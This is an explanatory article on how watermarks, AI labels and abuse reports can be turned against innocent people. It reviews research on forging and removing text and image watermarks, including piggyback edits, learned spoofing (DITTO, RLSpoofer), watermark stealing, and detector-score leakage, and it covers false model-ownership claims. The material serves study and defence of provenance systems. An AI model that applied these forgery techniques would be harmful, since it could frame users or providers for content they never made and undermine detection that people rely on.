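# How watermarks, AI labels, refusals and abuse reports are turned against innocent people

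## Safety signals and the four ways to misuse them

A safety signal is a mark, label, match, refusal or report that gives a person or computer system a reason to treat something as suspect. Many such signals are now common online. AI companies hide watermarks in the images, text, video and audio that their models produce. People don't notice these patterns, but a matching detector can find them. Some cameras and editing programs attach a digitally signed record of a file's history, usually in a format called Content Credentials, or C2PA. Platforms show AI labels on posts and compare uploads with lists of known illegal files. AI systems refuse some tasks, and users report abuse.

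Watermarks, AI labels, refusals and abuse reports exist to protect people. But they do harm when applied to the wrong target, and someone can cause that on purpose.

A wrong signal does more harm the more people consult it. Google's image watermark, SynthID, is probably the largest example. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google had used it on over ten billion images and video frames, when only trusted testers could use the checking service. A year later Google opened a standalone checking platform to the public. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presented the platform as a way to recognise content from Google's AI and from its industry partners' tools.

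### From issuer to target

Every safety signal involves four parties. An issuer applies the signal, a detector or human reviewer reads it, someone acts on the reading, and a target bears the consequences.

| Signal | Issuer | Reader | Who acts | Who bears the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | an AI company | the company's detector | whoever ran the check | the person who posted the image |
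| Signed record of origin | a camera or software maker | verification software | a platform that shows an AI label | the photographer |
| List of illegal files | the organisation that keeps the list | matching software | a platform that closes accounts | the account's owner |
| Refusal | an AI system | the person or program that set the task | the same person or program, by dropping the task | whoever needed the result |
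| Abuse report | a user | a moderator | the platform | the reported account |

In a small case from November 2026, the US congressman Ro Khanna posted a football photo on X, and a community note (a correction that X users write and X shows under a post) declared the image "AI-generated, as confirmed by OpenAI's official verification tool". Khanna replied that AI had only blurred one of the family pictures, for privacy, according to Marsden's *Ro Khanna Admits Using AI on Football Photo After Community Note*. The checker was apparently right that an AI tool had touched the file, but the note's writers wrongly described an edited photo as an AI-generated one. Nothing in Marsden's article suggests that this was an attack.

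The tool that reads a watermark can also make mistakes on its own. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories found that Google's Gemini chatbot, which can check files for SynthID, contradicted its own earlier result for the same video. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) described consistent false positives and false negatives under certain conditions, apparently because the chatbot mixed up results within one conversation, which even a perfect watermark would not have prevented.

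### Removal and forgery

Attackers may remove a watermark so that a detector misses it, or forge one so that a detector finds it on content its issuer never marked. Many researchers call forgery spoofing. According to Gowal and colleagues, an attacker removes a mark to obscure where content came from, and perhaps to claim it, but forges one to "wrongly attribute ownership of a potentially incriminating piece of content" to a victim.

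Resistance to one kind of failure is no evidence of resistance to another, so a test has to count them separately. *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (2026) does this for a system that tracks successive authorised versions of an image. Its attacks produced about 13,000 images from 480 originals, and its scoring separates authorised versions that lose their status from unauthorised edits that the verifier accepts.

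Some watermarks can be both removed and forged. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) reports laboratory results in AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen marked image above a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. After a removal attack, the AUC for four published schemes fell below 0.1, so the stripped images usually looked less marked than images that had never carried a watermark. After a forgery attack that needed only one leaked watermarked image, the AUC for the forgeries was nearly 1.0. These results are for academic schemes and do not carry over to SynthID or any other commercial watermark.

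The usual protection against forgery is a secret key, which determines a watermark's pattern or makes a digital signature. Without the key, a stranger should be unable to make a valid mark. *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance*, for instance, assumes an attacker who has the public software for writing and reading marks and lacks only the key.

Attackers can also copy an existing watermark onto another image. *CSGuard* (2026) describes a forgery that makes the verifier wrongly attribute a malicious image to a legitimate user. The forger needs neither the model that made the original nor any knowledge of the watermarking method. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) describes an attacker who chooses a victim and needs only one of that user's images to make counterfeits that carry the user's mark. Both are laboratory demonstrations in which the user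 is blamed even though the key stays secret.

As a remedy, researchers propose content binding, which ties a mark to the content it was issued for, so that the mark fails when someone moves it elsewhere. Gowal and colleagues train SynthID with this aim. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tested the idea by measuring what share of a hidden code's bits a forger could get right. Binding the code to the image pushed that share toward one half, the same as guessing, while a comparison scheme without binding remained highly vulnerable.

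### Four routes to an innocent target

Forgery is the most studied way to turn a safety signal against someone who did nothing wrong, but it isn't the only one, and it may not be the easiest. There are four:

1. Forging the mark. Someone transfers the hidden pattern from a stranger's AI image to an abusive one, and the provider's records lead to the stranger.
2. Getting the real issuer to put a genuine mark on innocent content. Someone has an AI editor make a trivial change to a true news photograph, and the editor marks the result as it marks everything.
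3. Making innocent content match what a detector looks for. Someone alters a harmless picture until matching software takes it for a file on a list of illegal images.
4. Lying to whoever handles reports. A competitor tells a marketplace that a shop sells counterfeits, and the marketplace suspends the shop (when many accounts do this together, it is mass reporting).

The defences differ because the misuses happen at different steps in the process. Keeping the key secure and binding the mark to the content both work against forged marks. Neither helps when a genuine mark is on a true photograph, because the issuer did apply the mark to that image. The label's wording can help there if it distinguishes "edited with AI" from "made by AI". None of these defences stops someone from lying to a moderator, because the lie bypasses the technology.

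Forging a mark and forcing a match overlap more than the list suggests. Neural networks read many modern watermarks, and small, often invisible changes to an image can cause such a network to make a mistake. Gowal and colleagues count these changes as a forgery tool because they can make the detector "fire incorrectly", reporting a watermark that no one copied into the image.

Innocent content can also carry a genuine mark or trigger a false match by accident. The genuine mark on Khanna's photo was an accident of this kind. Rawad Baroud, the chief executive of the detector company ZeroGPT, explained some causes of false matches in May 2026 to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. He wrote that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can all get real images flagged as AI. An outsider who sees only the flag can't tell whether someone caused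 it deliberately.

### What a false positive rate measures

The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that a detector wrongly flags. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A detector runs one million checks a day, 800,000 of them on real images, and its false positive rate is 1 in 10,000:

800,000 × 1/10,000 = 80 wrong flags a day

That comes to 29,200 a year. If the other 200,000 images all come from AI and the detector catches every one, 80 of the day's 200,080 flags are wrong, or one in 2,501. Anyone who trusts a flag will nearly always be right, which makes it harder for the owners of the 80 real images to be believed, because their denials sound like those of people who did use AI. The share of flags that are wrong depends on the mix of images as well as the detector. If the same tool checks an archive of 800,000 real photographs and 20 AI images, 80 of its 100 flags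 are false.

In real detectors, the operator sets a threshold that determines the false positive rate. Gowal and colleagues compared watermarking systems at a rate of 0.1 percent, which would mean 800 wrong flags a day in the illustration, and they argue that the rates worth studying are far below 1 percent. To set the threshold, they score *n* images known to carry no watermark. For a new image, they count how many of those score at least as high, add one, and divide by *n* + 1. The result is a p-value. If the detector flags only images with p-values at or below a limit, its false positive rate stays at or below that limit. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 unwatermarked images.

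The guarantee is an average over new images that resemble the collection, so the detector can still work badly for a particular group. Baroud told NewsGuard that news images from conflict zones often combine several of the qualities that mislead ZeroGPT's detector. That detector judges an image by its appearance rather than by a watermark, so its errors may differ from SynthID's. Google's tool has also made errors. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that it had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. An error rate can't be calculated from these five cases because nobody outside Google knows how many real images the tool had passed correctly.

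This arithmetic does not account for attackers. The false positive rate is the probability that a detector flags an innocent image *drawn at random*. A victim of forgery needs to know the probability that it flags an innocent image somebody chose and altered, which can't be calculated from the false positive rate. A detector can be wrong about one in 10,000 ordinary images and still be wrong about nearly every image made to deceive it.

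Each of the 800,000 real images has a 1 in 10,000 risk of being falsely flagged by chance, which produces about 80 wrong flags a day. An attacker whose forgeries work nine times in ten can choose which photograph to target and when, and will probably succeed at the first attempt. The operator's total for that day then rises from about 80 to about 81, well within the ordinary daily variation. So a low false positive rate is a good reason to doubt that a flag arose by accident, but not to conclude that the person it points to is guilty.

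### The joe job

The trick is much older than AI watermarks. In January 1997 it was used against Joe Doll, who gave away free web pages at joes.com and did not allow users to advertise them by spam. Doll took down one user's page for breaking this rule. Leber, whose company Hurricane Electric hosted the site, reports in *Update on mail bombing threats* (1997) that the user sent a threatening note demanding the page back, then a second note announcing a revenge mailing of one million messages.

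The complaints began on Friday 3 January. Somebody with a dial-up account at IBM's internet service was sending spam under Doll's name and address, in language meant to enrage recipients. They retaliated against joes.com with mail bombs and floods of junk traffic, which threatened Hurricane Electric's whole business. IBM closed the accounts on Monday, but forged messages kept arriving, apparently from a queue that nobody had cleared. The FBI told Leber that the federal computer-crime statute did not apply, and the company did not pursue the matter further.

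Leber estimated that if one percent of a million recipients have technical skills, the victim gains 10,000 capable enemies. A later message, *what to do about joe-jobs?* (Leber, 2003), corrected a common belief that bounced mail had overwhelmed the site. The bounces were easy to handle, and the damage came from angry recipients. They sincerely objected to the spam and retaliated against the apparent sender, so the attacker only had to forge the sender's name.

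The technique became known as a joe job, and businesses became targets too. Thomas's *Sabotage! Coping With The Joe Job* recounts two attacks on the online shop BoxedArt.com in June and October 2003 and calls them "competitive sabotage", which is the target's interpretation of the motive. Thomas warns that complaints also go to the victim's web host, domain registrar and payment services, any of which may cut the victim off under its own anti-spam rules. Thomas adds that spam filters may blacklist the domain long afterwards.

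Sender authentication later addressed the problem of forged sender addresses. Under the DMARC standard, currently set out in Herr and Levine (2026), *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, a receiving mail server checks whether a domain's owner authorised the use of its name, and a message that fails "should not affect the Author Domain's reputation". The rule is narrow, because it covers neither lookalike domains nor a false display name beside a real address. But it shields the apparent sender from consequences when evidence of authorship is missing, and many newer safety signals lack this protection.

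### Who can be harmed

Doll was a private person with a small site, and BoxedArt was a business that suspected a competitor. Less obviously, misused watermarks and AI labels can also discredit true photographs and harm AI providers. A true picture of a war crime becomes less convincing once a detector has flagged it as AI-generated, even if nobody accuses the photographer of anything. Whoever the picture incriminates can then dismiss it as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. A forged watermark on an abusive image makes it look as if the AI provider's model produced it, and the company then has to say that its own detector is wrong.

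## Forging the watermark in AI text

A text watermark is hidden in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at many steps several tokens would work equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather, where "overcast" and "grey" would mean nearly the same thing. The provider uses a secret key to make these choices. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text's words match it more often than they would by chance.

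A forged text watermark usually implicates a company. According to Anthropic, the watermark in text from its Claude models contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a chat, so nobody can use it to frame a particular customer. A forger can still attribute a lie to the provider, and the lie may also hurt someone else. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) mentions a forger who inserts a name into a defamatory sentence and another who fabricates evidence of compliance.

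### The green-list watermark

Much of the research on forged text concerns a scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before each new token, the software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary, typically 50,000 tokens or more, into a green list and a red list. The split looks random to anyone without the key. The software then raises the scores of all green tokens by a fixed amount, and the model draws its next token from the adjusted scores. This makes green tokens more likely when many continuations would do, but it has almost no effect when one continuation is almost certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack". Because the split changes with the preceding token, no word is always green, and readers don't notice the model favouring particular words.

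Detection doesn't require the language model. The holder of the key recreates the list for every position and counts the green words. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will hit green about as often as the green share of the vocabulary predicts. With *T* for the length of the text, *γ* for the green share and *s* for the number of green words, the detector computes:

z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

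The numerator is the surplus of green words over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. In a 200-word text with a green share of 0.25, the expected count is 50 green words and the standard deviation is 6.12. If the detector counts 80, the surplus is 30 and z = 30/6.12 = 4.90.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of z > 4, which in theory gives three false positives per 100,000 unmarked texts. The text in the example needs 75 green words to pass this threshold. In a test on 200-token passages from a small open model, with half the vocabulary green, the detector caught 98.4 percent of marked texts at the same threshold. Most of the misses were passages where the model had few likely words to choose from, such as text it had memorised.

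The theoretical false positive rate assumes that each word is an independent draw, but repeated phrases break that assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that contains the full name forty times gets forty green words from a single draw. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warned that the detector might then mistake a person's repetitive writing for a machine's, even with no attacker involved, and they advised counting each repeated phrase only once.

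### Small edits that keep the mark

Providers want a watermark to survive ordinary editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated how much editing theirs could survive, using a strict version in which half the vocabulary is green and the model writes only green words. If an attacker knows every green list and changes 200 words out of 1,000, choosing each change to weaken the watermark as much as possible, the text still has a z-score of about 6.3. They concluded that removing the watermark from a long text generally requires changing at least a quarter of it.

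A forger can exploit this durability. Suppose that the 200-word text in the earlier example says that a medicine is safe for children, and somebody changes "safe" to "dangerous". The edit affects at most two of the words that the detector scores: the new word itself, and the word after it, whose green list depends on the word before. If both were green and both turn red, the count drops from 80 to 78:

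z = (78 − 50) / 6.12 = 4.57

The text now means the opposite of what the model wrote, and the detector still attributes it to the provider.

One edit can remove at most two green words. In this text, a word has a 40 percent chance of being green (80 out of 200). A replacement picked without the key has a 25 percent chance, and so does the word that follows it. Each edit therefore removes 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 green words on average. Sixteen scattered edits, which are plenty for a false accusation, leave an expected 75.2 green words, still just above the 75 that the detector requires.

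Pang and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, showed that features meant to make text watermarks more robust also expose them to simple attacks of this kind, called piggyback spoofing. The attacker needs some watermarked text, which any user of the model can request, but no key, detector or technical skill. *DualGuard* (2025) adds that the altered text is nearly indistinguishable from a harmless paraphrase, and that the provider cannot control a text after the model has produced it.

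The forger has to stay close to what the model originally wrote. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) regard this as a substantial restriction in *RLSpoofer*, and it does rule out texts the model would refuse to write in any form. The restriction matters less to someone who only wants to reverse a recommendation or swap a name.

Making the mark more fragile does not easily solve the problem. If the green list depends on the previous four words instead of one, changing a word affects the scores of only five words in a text of 200. A mark that broke at the first changed word would also disappear when someone corrected a typing error, so it would no longer help anyone recognise AI text. Some newer designs add a second, fragile mark beside the durable one. Changing the detection threshold can't solve the problem either, because an edit that reverses the meaning can be smaller than the honest edits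 the mark has to survive.

The remaining option is to claim less for a positive result. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive" and notes that someone may have modified the content, or combined it with other material, after Claude processed it. This caveat accurately reflects what the mathematics supports, but it protects the provider only if the people who read the detector's result also know about it.

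### Attacks that learn the pattern from outputs

To watermark a text of their own choosing, forgers have to find out which words the key favours. They can learn this from a large sample of the model's output. Under a fixed key, the same preceding words always lead to the same favoured words, so those words follow them more often than they would without the watermark.

The early attacks needed many queries or some knowledge of the scheme. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues sent about a million queries to an open model to estimate the green lists that follow 181 common words. A person could then use those lists to write sentences that the detector attributed to the model. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev automated the process by comparing watermarked output with ordinary text. They reported average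 success above 80 percent for both forgery and removal, at a cost below $50.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, instead trained a second model on watermarked text until it produced the watermark by itself. When they had this model write harmful text, the median p-value was 0.002 at a median length of 593 tokens. One unwatermarked text in 500 would have a p-value that low by chance. This is suggestive evidence of a watermark, but a detector set to z > 4 would have classified more than half of these forgeries as unwatermarked.

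Forgery success rates depend heavily on the set-up. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a small re-test on the green-list scheme in *MarkSec*. The detector accepted at most 1 percent of forgeries made with Jovanović's method but 98 to 100 percent of those made with De-Mark, which can draw on the model's word probabilities. When the texts also had to be of acceptable quality, De-Mark's success rate was 47 to 64 percent.

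#### DITTO

In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) extended the idea of an imitating model. They trained a small open model on about 10,000 outputs of a watermarked model, and it picked up some of the watermark. They then measured how the training had shifted the small model's word preferences and averaged the shift over many contexts, which cancels most topic-specific effects and leaves mainly the watermark. They applied this shift to a third model that had never seen watermarked text. The forger needs the victim model's outputs, but doesn't need its key or detector, or to know which watermarking scheme it uses.

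The main targets were two open Llama models, with three and eight billion parameters, that An and colleagues had watermarked themselves. The table gives the percentage of texts that the detector flagged, at a threshold intended to flag 1 percent of unwatermarked text. Each range spans the results for both models.

| Watermark and task | Genuine marked text | DITTO forgeries | Unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
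| Green-list, book reports | 75–79 | 70–99 | 8–9 |
| Green-list, creative writing | 68–82 | 76–93 | 11–14 |
| SynthID-Text, creative writing | 97–98 | 84–89 | 6–15 |
| SynthID-Text, book reports | — | 6–13 | 7–9 |

On the green-list scheme, the detector flagged forgeries as watermarked about as often as genuine text. For the smaller victim model, it flagged 99 percent of the forged book reports and only 79 percent of the genuine ones, so a strong reading is not evidence that a watermark is authentic. The attack also worked, though less well, on victims from a different model family. The detector flagged between 43 and 55 percent of texts that imitated OpenAI's GPT-OSS or Microsoft's Phi-4.

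Results were mixed for SynthID-Text, the text version of Google's watermark. Most of the forged creative writing passed as watermarked, but the forged book reports did so no more often than ordinary unmarked text. An and colleagues conclude that their method has a "universal ability" to imitate such biases, but their book-report results contradict this. The test set had only 100 texts, so differences of a few points mean little. The last column should show about 1 percent throughout, but the detector's actual false positive rate was several times the intended one, which makes the forgeries look somewhat more successful than they were.

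#### RLSpoofer

Huang and colleagues gave their forger a harder task, which was to reword an existing text so that the detector finds the watermark but the meaning stays the same. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model on only 100 pairs, each an unmarked text and the watermarked model's paraphrase of it. The rewards were larger at points in a sentence where several words would fit, since a change there does the least damage to the meaning. Training a four-billion-parameter forger took about an hour and a half on four GPUs.

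The target was again an open Llama model that the researchers had watermarked themselves, this time with six schemes, which did not include SynthID-Text. A forgery counted as a success only if the detector flagged it and its meaning scored close enough to the original on an automatic measure. Across 400 test texts, the four-billion-parameter attacker succeeded 58.0 percent of the time on the green-list scheme, 62.0 percent on PF, which changes how the model draws its words instead of raising their scores, and 36.3 percent on PMark, which works at the level of meaning.

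On the green-list scheme, the advance was in using less data. Plain imitation in the style of Gu and colleagues reached 57.0 percent with the same attacker, but it used 10,000 pairs. The 62.0 percent on PF looks like a breakthrough because earlier methods had almost always failed there.

That figure is less stable than it appears, however. The success rate on PF was 20.8 percent with 50 training pairs and 25.3 percent with 200, and it peaked sharply in between, at the number Huang and colleagues used for their main results. An attacker trained only on text marked with SWEET, a variant of the green-list scheme, also forged the PF mark in 47 percent of cases. This is hard to explain if the attacker learns one key's preferences. The PF detector may have been responding partly to something else in the reworded texts.

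When DITTO was re-tested in the same experiments, it succeeded on the green-list scheme in only 1.0 to 36.5 percent of cases, depending on the attacking model. Much of the gap comes from requiring the forged text to keep the original meaning. On another green-list variant, called EWD, the detector flagged 94.3 percent of DITTO's texts, but only 56.0 percent passed both the detection test and the meaning test. DITTO can therefore work well for putting a company's mark on any plausible text, but it is poorly suited to putting that mark on a particular statement.

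#### Longer contexts

The difficulty of forging a watermark seems to depend heavily on how many preceding tokens determine the favoured words. Milis and colleagues tested attacks in which the forger learns from a collection of outputs. These attacks marked most of the texts when the context was two tokens, but succeeded at most 3 percent of the time when it was three. A likely reason is that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs but 125 trillion triples, so a forger sees most triples too rarely to learn anything about them.

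A longer context isn't a complete defence, though. In the re-test by Li and colleagues, De-Mark also had high success rates in runs with a three-token context, but these were against a different watermark and with more access to the model. A longer context also means that every honest edit damages more of the watermark.

### What a detector's answers reveal

These learned attacks all work without a detector. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed that providers could publish their detectors so that social media platforms and others could run them. Most providers have kept theirs private, partly because they fear that attackers would use the detector's results to improve their forgeries.

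Milis and colleagues measured how much the answers help. They took 1,000 human-written replies to Reddit questions and tried to alter them so that a detector would flag them as AI-generated. They applied the watermarks to an open model themselves and used a detection threshold that allows one false positive in 1,000.

The forger succeeded at most 0.4 percent of the time without a detector and without first learning the watermark's pattern. A detector that answers only yes or no raised this to at most 1.1 percent. Such a detector shows whether a text counts as watermarked, but not which changes bring it closer. When the detector gave a score for every token, the forger could have a language model reword the whole text while steering it towards high-scoring words. This succeeded 79 percent of the time on the green-list scheme, where replacing individual words worked less than 2 percent of the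 time. Replacing individual words succeeded 56 percent of the time on Gumbel-max, a scheme that uses the key to steer the random choice of words without changing the model's probabilities for them.

The format of a detector's answer therefore matters more than whether the public can use the detector. A detector that reports a p-value for the whole text is almost as dangerous as one that scores each token, because a forger can change one word and see how the p-value changes. A company that wants to open its detector to the public can keep most of the benefit, at little extra risk of forgery, by returning only a verdict, without a score, and limiting the number of queries. Milis and colleagues go further and propose publishing only half of the key, so that the private half can be used to expose many of the forgeries.

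### SynthID-Text and deployed services

In all the 2025 and 2026 experiments described so far, the researchers attacked open models that they had watermarked themselves. Whether someone could forge the watermarks of the large commercial services matters more to the public. SynthID-Text is the relevant scheme here because Google DeepMind tried it on part of its Gemini chatbot's traffic, and Anthropic says that Claude's text watermark is a version of it. By December 2026, Anthropic listed text watermarks for all its current models and many older ones.

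SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament rather than a green list. The model draws many candidate tokens from its own probabilities to enter the tournament. In each round, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine whether each candidate gets a 0 or a 1. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, a random draw decides ties, and the overall winner becomes the next token. The detector computes the same values for the finished text and averages them. The average is about one half in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

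The tournament leaves the model's word frequencies unchanged when averaged over all possible keys, so readers can't see any loss of quality. But a provider uses a fixed set of keys, and with those keys a given context always favours the same candidate words. DITTO captured this regularity in creative writing.

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, shows how hard it is to apply such findings to a commercial service. He tested whether an outsider without the key could tell that Claude's text carries a watermark at all, and did not attempt a forgery. A published test for this purpose worked on a local model with standard SynthID-Text, but it found no watermark in any of ten initial configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

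A small difference in the software might account for this. SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked when the same context has already occurred. The standard code checks only the model's own output for earlier occurrences. Desyatirikov changed the local copy to check the user's prompt as well. The published test, which has the model repeat a sentence from the prompt, could then no longer detect the watermark, although it was still active everywhere else. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works this way, but the experiment shows that one undisclosed detail can decide a test's outcome.

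A redesigned test found that the words Fable chose depended strongly on the preceding digits. The result was still "inconclusive" under the rules Desyatirikov had fixed in advance, because Fable refused 44 percent of the requests and refused some contexts far more often than others. Better evidence came in November 2026, after Anthropic had begun marking an older model, Claude Sonnet 5. Given the same prompts as in September, Sonnet 5 refused none and now showed an effect and pattern similar to Fable's. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic also lists as marked, showed no such effect.

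Several Claude models show matching patterns, as one would expect if they share keys that stay the same over time. A learned forgery also relies on stable keys, so forgery is a real possibility, but there is no basis for estimating how often it would succeed. The context length in Claude's version is not public, and in experiments by Milis and colleagues, a single extra token was the difference between an attack that usually worked and one that nearly always failed. DITTO's 84 to 89 percent applies to creative writing by small Llama models with a research copy of SynthID-Text, and does not give the chance of forging text by Gemini or Claude.

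Piggyback editing is the crudest attack on text, but also the most credible one against a deployed service, because it does not depend on these unknowns. The forger starts with genuine output and does not need the key, and Anthropic expects that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely".

### False claims that one model was copied from another

Companies may also use watermarks to protect their models. A competitor can train a model cheaply on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. If those outputs carry a watermark, the new model picks up traces of it, because it learns to produce more of the words that the watermark's key favoured. Sander and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, called this effect radioactivity and presented it as a way to find out what a model was trained on. An and colleagues note that even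 a small fraction of marked text in the training data can leave a statistically detectable trace.

Their experiments also included small models given ordinary training on marked text alone, with no attempt to amplify the trace. The detector flagged these models' text 34 to 93 percent of the time for the green-list scheme and 11 to 43 percent of the time for SynthID-Text. The trace would presumably be much weaker in a model whose training data contained only occasional marked text.

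A trace of this kind is weak proof of theft, because it shows at most that the training data contained watermarked text, not how the text got there. People post watermarked chatbot text on the web, and a company that collects web pages for training can pick it up without ever querying the other company's model.

In DITTO, the deception is deliberate. The forger takes a model that never trained on the victim's outputs and adds the extracted watermark pattern as it writes. An and colleagues had in mind fake news that readers would blame on a trusted provider. An auditor who checked the same texts for signs of copying would also wrongly conclude that the model had learned from the victim.

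Honest auditors can also make this mistake if they rely on the detector's nominal error rate. In the DITTO tests, the detector flagged 6 to 15 percent of texts by models that had no contact with the watermark, instead of the intended 1 percent. To an auditor who expects one flag in 100 texts, fifteen look like overwhelming evidence. Auditors can guard against this by running the same test on several models known to be independent and comparing the suspect model's results with theirs.

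*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct method for a dishonest accuser. Model ownership resolution procedures settle who owns a model. Typically, the accuser gives a judge a set of unusual test inputs, and the judge checks whether the suspect model answers them in the same peculiar way as the accuser's own. Independent models should disagree on such inputs, so agreement counts as evidence of copying. The designers of these procedures had worried mainly about thieves who disguise a stolen model and had paid little attention to accusers who lie.

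The accuser can cheat because they supply the inputs. Small changes to an input that mislead one neural network often mislead others too, even if different people trained them on different data. If the accuser secretly picks inputs changed in this way, an innocent company's model will also give the "stolen" answers. The judge sees only the inputs and the answers, so can't tell whether the models agree because one was stolen or because they share a weakness. In the experiments, these false claims succeeded against every procedure that fitted the general pattern, and also against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, Rekognition. This was a laboratory demonstration and did not involve text watermarks.

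To stop accusers from choosing their own evidence, Liu and colleagues propose that the judge, or another trusted party, generate the test inputs or verify that the accuser generated them by the agreed procedure. This makes each dispute slower and more expensive, because the judge has to do much of the computing. The equivalent precaution for text watermarks is cheaper. Someone other than the accuser should collect the suspect model's outputs, because a company that holds the key can produce as much marked text as it likes and claim it came from a rival.

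## Forging the watermark in AI images

An image watermark can implicate a particular customer, while Anthropic says its text watermark can't. Many image watermarks hide a message, a string of zeros and ones, and the provider decides whether it identifies the company, the model or the person who requested the picture. If someone copies the message onto an abusive image, the blame falls on whoever it identifies. What a forger needs to copy it depends largely on where the provider puts the mark.

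### Marks in the pixels and marks in the noise

A provider can add a watermark to a finished picture by changing its pixels. In many current schemes, one neural network (the encoder) adds a faint pattern and another (the decoder) reads it back. Developers train the two networks together and limit how visible the changes are. The encoder works on pictures from any model, so a company can use one scheme for all its image models. The drawback is that every mark alters the picture slightly.

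Alternatively, the provider can add the watermark before the picture is generated. Most AI image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to pictures and teach a network to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by the user's prompt, until a picture remains. In a widely used version, only the starting noise is random, so the same noise and prompt always give the same picture.

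The provider can choose starting noise that looks random but contains a secret pattern. One scheme, Tree-Ring, writes concentric rings into the frequencies of the noise. Another, Gaussian Shading, uses a secret code to decide which range each noise value falls in, while the values as a whole still follow the usual bell curve. Researchers call these semantic watermarks because the pattern influences what the picture shows rather than being laid over it as a separate layer.

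To find such a mark, the detector estimates the starting noise from the finished picture by inversion, which means running the diffusion process backwards. At each step it adds back the noise that the network would have removed. It then compares the final estimate with the secret pattern. The estimate is imperfect, but usually good enough to recognise the pattern even after someone has compressed, cropped or blurred the picture.

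Inversion is slow, though, and Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run far more often than encoders, since platforms may want to check most uploads. This was one of their reasons for putting SynthID in the pixels. Noise-based marks were still a research topic when Dong, Shuai and colleagues (2025) wrote in *WMCopier* that nobody had deployed one in practice.

### How many bits have to match

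A detector for a pixel mark typically reads a message from the image and counts how many bits agree with the provider's. In an unmarked image, each bit has about an even chance of agreeing, as if the detector were tossing coins. Dong and colleagues give the example of a 40-bit message, where a false positive rate below 5 percent requires at least 26 matching bits. The probability of getting 26 or more heads in 40 tosses confirms this:

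P(at least 26 of 40) = [C(40,26) + C(40,27) + … + C(40,40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.040

C(40,26) is the number of ways to choose which 26 of the 40 bits match. A threshold of 25 would wrongly identify 7.7 percent of unmarked images as watermarked, so 26 is the lowest threshold that meets the target.

The detector has to tolerate some wrong bits because ordinary compression and cropping damage the message. A forger can therefore get 14 of the 40 bits wrong and still pass.

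A false positive rate of 5 percent is common in research but far too lenient for a public service. By the same calculation, a rate below 0.1 percent requires 31 matching bits. Gowal and colleagues distrust such calculations at very low rates because a decoder's errors on real images may not behave like coin tosses. They set their threshold from tests on unmarked images.

### Forging with thousands of marked images

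Some earlier forgery methods required more access than an outsider normally has. One method from 2021 learned from pairs of images showing the same picture before and after marking, but a customer of an AI service never sees the unmarked version. Dong and colleagues assumed a forger who has only marked images, which anyone can get by using the service or collecting pictures that other customers have posted.

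Researchers trained a new diffusion model on 5,000 watermarked images. Diffusion models learn to produce images that resemble their training data, so this one also learned the faint pattern that all the images shared. When it lightly reworked an ordinary photograph, it added the pattern without changing the subject. A forger can do this without learning the watermark's message or how the scheme works.

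The table shows how well the forgeries worked against four openly published schemes and the watermark Amazon used for its Titan image generator. Each range covers four test collections, three of real photographs and one of AI images. For the open schemes, the threshold was set to accept 5 percent of unmarked images as watermarked.

| Watermark | Status | Message bits correct | Forgeries accepted |
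|---|---|---|---|
| DWT-DCT | open scheme | 85–89% | 86–95% |
| HiDDeN | open scheme | 98–99% | 99.8–100% |
| RivaGAN | open scheme | 90–99% | 97–100% |
| Stable Signature | open scheme | 96–98% | 99.8–100% |
| Amazon Titan | deployed service | not public | 99–100% |

On average, the detectors of the four open schemes accepted 97.4 percent of the forgeries. They accepted 93.8 percent of those made by the method that learns from pairs, even though it had extra access, and 11.3 percent of those made by a simpler attack that averages many marked images to expose the pattern.

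A stricter threshold would probably not have stopped most of these forgeries. RivaGAN's message has 32 bits. If each bit in an unmarked image matches with the odds of a coin toss, keeping the false positive rate below 0.1 percent would mean requiring 26 matching bits, or 81 percent. The average forgery matched at least 90 percent. DWT-DCT also has 32 bits, but its forgeries were closer to the threshold, so more of them would fail.

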